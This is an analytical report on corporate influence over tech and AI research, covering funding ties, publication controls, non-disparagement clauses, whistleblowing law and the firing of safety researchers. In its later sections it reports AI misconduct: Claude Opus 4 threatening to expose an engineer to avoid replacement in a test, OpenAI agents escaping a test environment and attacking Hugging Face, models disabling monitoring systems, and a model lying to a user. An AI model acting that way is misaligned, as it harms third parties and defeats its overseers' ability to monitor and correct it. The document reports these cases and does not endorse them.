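Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that the technology companies governments might regulate also generate and control the evidence about their products. These companies also fund much of the outside research. The paper compares their control of the evidence to a world in which only the oil and gas giants had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. In contrast, tobacco companies could not stop doctors from counting cases of lung cancer, and anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon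 dioxide in the air.

Most of the methods they describe involve no fraud. A company can fund honest researchers whose research interests happen to suit it, and the money helps them rise to posts where they review other researchers' work. A social media company might prefer studies of why users share false stories, which draw attention away from its product, to studies of how its algorithm spreads them.

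Control over data gives a company more direct influence. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. After several papers had come out, they learned that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that this was deliberate. During a later study of the 2020 US election, which Facebook's owner, Meta, ran with academics, the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The published papers did not disclose these measures. Meta had an obvious reason to act during an election, but the researchers were then studying a platform with less harmful content than usual.

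Their statistical example is weaker. In a study of well-being, Meta researchers counted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. The election study applied a stricter rule to harms and other political effects. It found that people who left Facebook cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump. The probability of such a result by chance alone was 1.5%, which rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The team called the result not significant, though it would have counted as significant under the earlier rule. However, such a correction is good practice when a team tests many outcomes, and the two papers are fourteen years apart. Social scientists adopted much stricter standards in that time, which could explain the difference without any bias towards Meta.

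Most of the paper's cases come from social media, and its argument applies better to research on how AI affects users than to research on how released models behave. Outsiders can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and record the answers, and some developers let anyone download an entire model. It is much harder for outsiders to learn what millions of people ask a chatbot, or whether heavy users become lonelier, because the company holds the conversations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would keep some ties between companies and universities, since working with a company is often the only way to get data. They propose stricter disclosure, independent ethics review of company experiments, and legal rights of access to data such as those in the European Union's Digital Services Act.

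Much the same team then looked for signs of this influence in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*). They counted a paper as tied to industry if any author had recently taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or published with their staff. They found ties in 49% of the papers, though only 20% mentioned one anywhere. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the platforms' own dynamics.

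One would expect that pattern from steering, but it could also arise if people who study platform dynamics have less need of a company's cooperation. The study can't show whether company money changed anyone's interests or went to people who already had them. Its definition of an industry tie is also broad, since one recent paper with a Microsoft employee is enough to tie an article about Twitter to industry. On the other hand, the public records miss a lot. When the team checked academic editors' CVs, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them showed up in the public records.

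### Who publishes AI research, and who gets cited

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing, the field that produced chatbots, and found that 28% had a company author. The annual share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. They call every paper with a company author a conflict of interest, but by their definition a person can have a conflict without acting on it. About nine in ten of these papers also had an author with no company affiliation, so most were collaborations.

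In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues studied who funded AI papers rather than where their authors worked. They analyzed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, along with about 1.8 million citations these papers make and 2.3 million they receive. The data came from Scopus, a commercial database that extracts funders mainly from a paper's acknowledgements. Scopus lacked NeurIPS, so they used another conference in its place. They classified funders by hand and by matching names, and counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, a broader category than the title's "Big Tech".

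Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The recent fall may only mean that companies now announce major models in reports on their own websites. The figures are far below Bosten and Kleinberg's because they don't count salaries as funding. If Google employees write a paper and thank no funder, it would normally be counted as unfunded, so the unfunded papers are a poor stand-in for independent research.

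The gap in citations is large. For papers from 2018 to 2022:

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of the unfunded. These percentages match the h5-index divided by the number of papers, which tends to be higher for small groups. For example, if 10% of the papers in each of two groups have at least 100 citations and 5% have at least 200, a group of 1,000 papers has an index of 100, or 10% of its size, while a group of 4,000 has an index of 200, or 5%. The 12% figure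 therefore exaggerates the gap, but the gap is real, because the medians don't have this flaw.

A second measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, divides the citations a group of papers receives from AI papers by the number it would receive if citations were proportional to its share of papers. If industry funded 10% of papers and these received 15% of citations, the ratio would be 1.5. The ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their median of 10 citations.

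Gnewuch and Ruas measure insularity by comparing how often each group of papers cites its own group with how often all three groups cite it on average. Industry-funded papers give other industry-funded papers a share of their citations roughly 2 percentage points above that average. The gap was larger for the other two groups, so the data give no reason to single out industry as an echo chamber. Industry-funded papers also cite only slightly newer work, which is 4.8 years old on average, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cite.

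A citation gap would exist even if nobody were biased. Companies' advantages in staff and computing power could explain part of it, and part of the similar gap that Klinger and colleagues found. People also cite the Meta researchers' paper that introduced PyTorch, a free programming library, because they use the library. The medians aren't adjusted for a paper's year, subfield or authors. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%. Evidence of bias would have to show that readers cite a company's paper more than an equally good one from elsewhere, or that company papers reach conclusions more convenient for the companies.

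### The values in machine learning papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines what the field values, using the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Six researchers marked every quality that the papers' authors presented as desirable, in more than 3,500 sentences. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation to new cases in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 98% did not mention any possible harm. Pairs of researchers agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained, but agreed well on whether it discussed harm.

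Between the two periods, the share of papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines its values in ways that favour those who already have power. Defining performance as a high score on a huge dataset supports this conclusion, because few laboratories can process so much data. But valuing efficiency can also help poor laboratories, and engineers in most fields want their designs to work well. Linking the values to company money would require comparing papers with and without company ties. All 100 papers also came out before NeurIPS began to require statements about social impact in 2020, so the study describes older habits.

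A larger survey by Jiang, August and colleagues also leaves open whether researchers' values vary with funding. They plan to test this but have not yet done so. Their 2025 paper, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, much as Birhane's team had found. But specialists in operating systems and chip design also stressed performance and efficiency, so the emphasis on performance is not unique to AI. Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches miss values that authors express indirectly.

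### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the harshest account of company funding, compares technology companies with cigarette makers. The tobacco industry ran a public campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking and set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have given more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers often decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and preferred projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The motive became public in 1998, when lawsuits exposed the industry's internal documents.

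Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see how far technology companies could exert similar influence. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be established, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. The figure rises to 32 if internships, other jobs and student funding also count. Another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics disclosed too little to classify. They may differ from the 33 who disclosed more, so the true share could be well above or below 58%.

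In the same tables, 48 of the 83 professors who work on AI in general and whose funding is known had company money. That is 58%, the same share as among the ethicists, which weakens the suspicion that companies fund ethicists to win over critics. The funding looks more like general support for a useful field, though a company could still choose carefully which ethicists to fund.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from AI is harder to establish than a death from smoking. They compare these companies to tobacco companies partly because readers' dislike of tobacco makes them take conflicts of interest more seriously. The comparison may persuade readers, but their dislike of tobacco companies isn't evidence about Google. The tobacco case was conclusive because there was proof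 of how the funders chose what to support. Newer counts of industry ties in AI are larger and more careful, but they don't provide that proof.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of company funding point out that it also pays for criticism. Google sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on the social effects of technology, in each of its first three years, and Birhane and colleagues presented their paper there in 2022. Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, so his broadest count of academics with industry ties would include him. Such ties are evidently a poor guide to what a particular person will write. But the tobacco council also funded good research, so examples of criticism can't show whether companies fund less of it than an independent body would.

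Able researchers also attract money, which may be why the best known have the most company ties. In the social media study, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, and almost everyone with six or more papers in the top journals had a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they don't know whether prominence brings funding or the reverse. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following authors before and after they join a company, which would help answer this.

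Public funders also steer research. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI and the British funding cuts after Lighthill's report did more to redirect research than any company grant of the time. About half of the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's data acknowledge public or non-profit money, five times as many as acknowledge a company. But research councils' priorities are usually open to public argument, and the councils seldom sell the product under study. Google itself has treated a funder's interest as a reason for distrust. When the Campaign for Accountability criticised its payments to academics, Google replied that its rival Oracle funded the group.

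These data can detect only steering, one of the three ways an agenda can act, and they show a pattern of topics but not its cause. They can't reveal withholding, because they cover only published papers. They could reveal distortion if someone compared the papers' conclusions as well as counting authors and citations. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis that compared conclusions in nutrition research, where studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as independent ones to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. None of the studies of AI papers described here made that comparison.

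## What AI companies let their researchers publish and say

AI companies have four main controls over what their researchers publish and say. Managers who review a paper before publication can block it or change its wording. They can also impose an embargo, which delays the paper for a fixed time. Employment contracts may include confidentiality clauses, which protect secrets, and non-disparagement clauses, which forbid workers to criticise their employer. A company can also dismiss a researcher, which serves as a warning to those who remain.

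All of these controls have ordinary uses, so a control is not evidence of suppression until somebody shows what it held back and why.

### Review before publication at Google

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written in 2020 by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and several colleagues, argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudices from collections of web text too big for anyone to check. The title refers to its authors' view that these models produce fluent sentences without understanding them. Google told its employees who had worked on the paper to withdraw it or remove their names. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. Google refused and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning the order, according to *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute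 over research, diversity grows*, a February 2021 Reuters report in The Irish Times.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave staff two reasons for the decision. He said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. Either would be a normal reason to hold up a paper. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had only checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held a paper that criticised its technology to a stricter standard.

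Google had also introduced a separate review that year for papers on "sensitive topics", such as the oil industry and content recommendation, to keep them from getting the company into legal or regulatory trouble. Reuters reported in December 2020 that a manager had told researchers working on a paper about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but had added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Asking researchers to change a paper's tone for the company's benefit is a mild form of distortion. The evidence for it is unusually good because Reuters quoted the manager rather than relying on a colleague's guess about motives.

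Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's ethics team and co-wrote the paper, publicly criticised Gebru's removal and warned that the new review could lead to censorship. Google fired her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Even if that is true, the dismissal may have been retaliation, since a company can punish a critic for an offence it would forgive in someone else. To find out, an investigator would need to know how Google treated other employees who moved files.

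The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute made it famous. Google couldn't suppress it, because Gebru was well known and some of her co-authors worked elsewhere. If a junior employee had quietly abandoned a similar paper, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google published the transformer, and its rival OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Google has since become more guarded about its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Google said it was still committed to publishing research.

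An embargo protects a trade secret while the secret is most valuable, then ends. The delay hinders safety research, because outsiders may learn how a technique works only after millions of people are using a model that relies on it.

More seriously, one employee alleged to the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the developer time to fix the problem. These allegations rest on one anonymous source. If they are accurate, DeepMind wanted both to protect Gemini and to avoid a public fight, and in each case the public lost information about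 a product's safety.

### OpenAI's research on the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the economic research team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's de facto advocacy arm. WIRED reported this in December 2025, along with claims from unnamed sources that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy.

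After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research about them. He argued that OpenAI is responsible for the outcome because it is putting AI into the world. OpenAI also defended its economists' work as rigorous.

The evidence consists of Cunningham's message, Kwon's reply and the unnamed sources' accounts. It doesn't include a particular paper that OpenAI refused to release, so it better supports the charge that OpenAI steered its research than the charge that it withheld findings. A company is entitled to decide which economic questions it pays for, but readers then shouldn't treat its publications as a balanced sample of what its economists could have found. OpenAI had published uncomfortable results before. In 2023 its researchers and an academic colleague estimated that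 language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. Cunningham's complaint was that the company's attitude had changed since then, so the 2023 paper doesn't refute it.

OpenAI later started a programme for external research. Outside economists are freer to publish bad news, but only if they can choose their own questions and don't depend on the company for data. That dependence was the weakness of Meta's work with academics on the 2020 election.

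### OpenAI's exit agreements

Non-disparagement clauses can stop people from criticising a company after they leave it. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which can be worth millions of dollars. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned through a period of service.

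Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's account of how OpenAI pressured former employees to sign. In two cases she reviewed, they had seven days to decide, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and told him it could stop him from selling his equity. Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused and expected to lose his equity.

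OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents showing that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But he was responsible for knowing, as he acknowledged.

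OpenAI said it would release former employees from these obligations. Outsiders had trouble checking this, because the secrecy term meant they couldn't tell a silenced critic from a satisfied former employee. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed their release. It drew on a method that some internet companies had used to reveal secret government demands for customer data. A company would state on its website that it had never received such a demand, and could delete the statement if one arrived. Former employees could similarly announce that they were free to criticise OpenAI, and readers could judge whether those who didn't were still bound.

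Like OpenAI, Anthropic, whose leaders warn more about AI than most, had put non-disparagement clauses into some departing employees' agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, said the practice conflicted with the company's mission, and promised not to enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. Nobody has shown that Anthropic threatened to take back vested equity.

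### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies responded to the affair in June 2024 with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, according to Time. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories' central argument is that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. An employee who believes her company is about to release a dangerous but lawful product has little protection.

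The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not prohibit criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money that an employee has earned.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- It will let employees raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

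The last of these caused most of the disagreement. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported protection for whistleblowers but called this version a serious error. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, that some disclosures could be dangerous, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. The letter accepts that employees should first use an anonymous process, if an adequate one exists, and avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily, but it doesn't say who decides whether the process has failed. An employee whose warning the board has considered and rejected might wrongly think it failed.

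OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The letter is good evidence that some employees feared retaliation, but weaker evidence that they had particular dangers to reveal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had signed on principle and had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer.

### The lifetime clause in DeepMind's British contracts

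A similar clause became public at Google DeepMind in October 2026, after two researchers resigned over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing. He also said he had formally objected in September, without result. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current employees then checked their own contracts, and that some found the same wording.

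Google first responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff in a message that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, a spokesperson said that new employees' contracts no longer restrict their criticism of the company after they leave. Google has not said that it will amend existing contracts, and new employees still may not disparage the company while they work there. A promise not to enforce the clause protects employees less than deleting it would, because a later manager could change the policy. Paul (2026) reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that Google also says it has channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

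British law already voids part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer "in so far as" it tries to stop the worker from making a protected disclosure, so the rest of the clause can remain in force. A disclosure can qualify for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

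Suppose an engineer learns that her company skipped the tests that would show whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The clause probably can't stop her from reporting this to the proper regulator, because her report gives specific information about a danger to health and safety. But it may still bind her if she writes online that the company's leaders are reckless people who shouldn't be building AI, because that is an opinion and contains little information. Liguori's moral objection to military contracts would be hard to fit into the legal categories unless she could point to a breach of the law or a specific danger.

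The legal tests also differ for reports to an employer, a regulator and a wider audience such as the press, and protection is much harder to get for the last, according to *43J*, a guide from the British whistleblowing charity Protect. Yet the DeepMind employees want to warn the public. One of them told The Washington Post, in remarks that NDTV repeats, that people often have no other way to find out about harms from AI. A reform that takes effect in 2027 will not help them. It voids agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, and it doesn't apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

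An employee who doubted that Google could enforce the clause concluded that it must be meant to intimidate. A lawyer may instead have copied it from a standard contract without anyone giving it much thought. Either way, the effect on a cautious employee would be much the same, because she would have to risk a lawsuit to learn which parts are void.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

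Dismissals are the hardest cases to judge because employers usually keep their reasons private. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent the board a memo about weak security against foreign spies, and that the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

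A larger dispute followed in the autumn of 2026. That July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and made its safety researcher Tomek Korbak the technical contact. Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may be able to spot a dishonest plan in it. A model that does more of its reasoning internally may be more capable, but it is harder to monitor.

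On 1 September the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, investigators asked Korbak, Balesni and a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

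The former employees give different accounts of what the company told them. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He says that he had permission to discuss a proposal on monitorability with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

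In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the Astra story and say the leak damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. They also worry that OpenAI will use their dismissals as an excuse to reduce METR's access, and ask the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Balesni said in a post on X, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

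OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, cites clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. The company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that it gave no specific reasons. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

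The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Three people who had argued for more outside scrutiny lost their jobs within weeks of a major outside investigation, and Korbak says nobody gave him a reason in writing. But somebody had apparently leaked valuable information, and OpenAI had grounds to question people who discussed related subjects with an outsider. Disappearing messages are a common security precaution, as Korbak says, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared him. OpenAI's leaders publicly support the researchers' position on monitorability, and 394 of its employees had signed a petition on slowing AI development, so these views alone were evidently not enough to get someone fired.

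Even Balesni has expressed uncertainty about the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it had been a badly executed investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep". The internal investigation's findings would be the best evidence, but OpenAI has not released them. Whatever the motive, staff have a new reason to be careful about talking to outside safety groups. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to them.

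### What the companies held back

The evidence that companies limit what their researchers publish is strongest for research on harms to the public. The published Stochastic Parrots paper contains no trade secret, and Google's instruction about tone concerned another paper on the effects of a technology. OpenAI's economic research also belongs in this category, but the evidence for it is weaker. The only evidence that companies hold back findings that make their products look worse than a rival's is the anonymous account from DeepMind.

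Companies openly say that they protect trade secrets, and DeepMind's embargo is a clear example. But some of these secrets also matter for safety. A model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read, so an outsider who asks whether OpenAI's next model will be harder to monitor is asking about one of the company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic, which has the same difficulty, agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model designs with them. A company could be sincere about both safety and secrecy and still keep this information from the people who need it.

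There is less evidence that companies suppress fears about extinction. The lifetime clauses at OpenAI and DeepMind cover criticism of the company on any subject, so they would restrict someone from voicing such a fear only if that person blamed the company. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter say that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns, including about extinction. But none of these cases involves a company stopping a paper for arguing that AI might kill everyone.

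### What companies publish against themselves

AI companies also publish a good deal of bad news about their own products. With each major model, most large developers release a system card, which describes the model's abilities and how it behaved in safety tests. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 84% of the runs in which its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

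Companies also write risk reports, in which they argue for an overall judgement about danger instead of listing test results. In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage their users or developers, Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible. It gave METR an unredacted version to review, and METR published its own assessment, including its disagreements.

The Hugging Face investigation is a stronger example, because OpenAI let outsiders examine a serious failure. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. These findings alarmed many people in the industry, including Coxon. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, since another company was the victim. OpenAI also limited the inquiry. Its head of safety research wanted to keep its intellectual property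 out of view, and Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. In a later pilot that placed researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, inside OpenAI, the company redacted some of the findings METR could share.

OpenAI disclosed two occasions on which its models disabled monitoring systems. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about what it had done. This disclosure may be better evidence of candour, because an outsider would have found such behaviour much harder to discover than a break-in at another company.

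These publications show that AI companies don't hide every unwelcome finding. They can't show how much remains hidden, because the company usually chooses what goes into a system card. Some bad news also makes a product look impressive. A model that blackmails an engineer is alarming, but it sounds clever. A model that is simply less safe than a competitor's has no such appeal, and DeepMind allegedly blocked a result of that kind. A fairer test of candour would be whether a company publishes results that make its product look both dangerous and mediocre.

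### Whether companies that silence staff can be selling fear

Some people reject the charge that AI companies use talk of extinction as marketing. They argue that if such talk attracted investors, companies would encourage employees to join in, rather than make them sign non-disparagement clauses and fire them.

One problem with this argument is that companies have mostly not discouraged staff from voicing fears about AI. Achiam, criticising the Right to Warn letter, said that staff at leading AI companies had always been free to worry about catastrophe in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not reveal confidential information. He worked for one of those companies, so he had a reason to describe it favourably. But Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of human extinction while working at Anthropic, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition on slowing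 development.

The conclusion also doesn't follow, because a company can want to control how its staff discuss AI's dangers without wanting to suppress the discussion. An AI company might gain when its chief executive says that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and lose when a safety researcher says that the company's own safeguards don't work. Both statements express fear about AI, but only the first supports the case for investing in that company.

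This reply is plausible, but it can become impossible to refute, because a critic can call it marketing when a company lets its employees speak and message control when it silences them. The reply is useful only if we can draw a prediction from it. If companies are controlling the message, we would expect them to permit general warnings about AI and block specific evidence about their own failures.

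The record is mixed. The lifetime clauses fit the prediction, since they let people voice fears about AI but not criticise their employer. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra's lie and its decision to bring in METR don't fit, although the limits on METR's access do. Ordinary caution would also explain much of this behaviour. Companies that have never warned about extinction also dislike public criticism from their staff, and many use similar clauses.

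Non-disparagement clauses and dismissals are therefore poor evidence for or against the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. An internal message asking someone to make a warning more frightening would be much better evidence for it. The only instruction about tone in any of these cases came from a Google manager in 2020, who asked researchers to sound more positive.

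## Philanthropic funding of research on AI risk

Most of the independent groups that study catastrophic risk from AI depend on a few rich donors rather than on AI companies. Many of these donors support effective altruism, and critics say they have paid for a field that shares their beliefs.

### The donors

The largest philanthropic funder of research on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its money. Between January 2024 and late 2025 it gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

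The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and allocated $34.33 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by the work described on their websites and finds that about 86% of the money went to AI. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, also makes grants, including some to online creators. Most of its wealth came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. The coins were worth about $665 million on paper, but that is the value of the whole donation, not a yearly budget.

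Coefficient and Tallinn's fund together give AI work roughly $130 million a year. Private investment in American AI is about 2,000 times as large, and US agencies outside defence allocated more than ten times as much to AI in 2021. Nearly all the private investment pays for building AI, so these comparisons understate the donors' importance. US federal agencies have little interest in funding research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors. In that small field, a few donors can have the kind of influence that ARPA had over AI as a whole in the 1960s.

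Foundations also pay for research on present harms. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In October 2025, Ford, MacArthur and eight other foundations pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public. That is about as much per year as Coefficient gives, so any suspicion that donors steer research applies to both groups.

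### How a grant becomes a career

Some grants pay for training, because donors who want more research on a subject need people to do it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs young researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund that expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to justify the rest, much as a venture capitalist would.

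Other grants fund organizations that can hire people with this training. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before it opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity.

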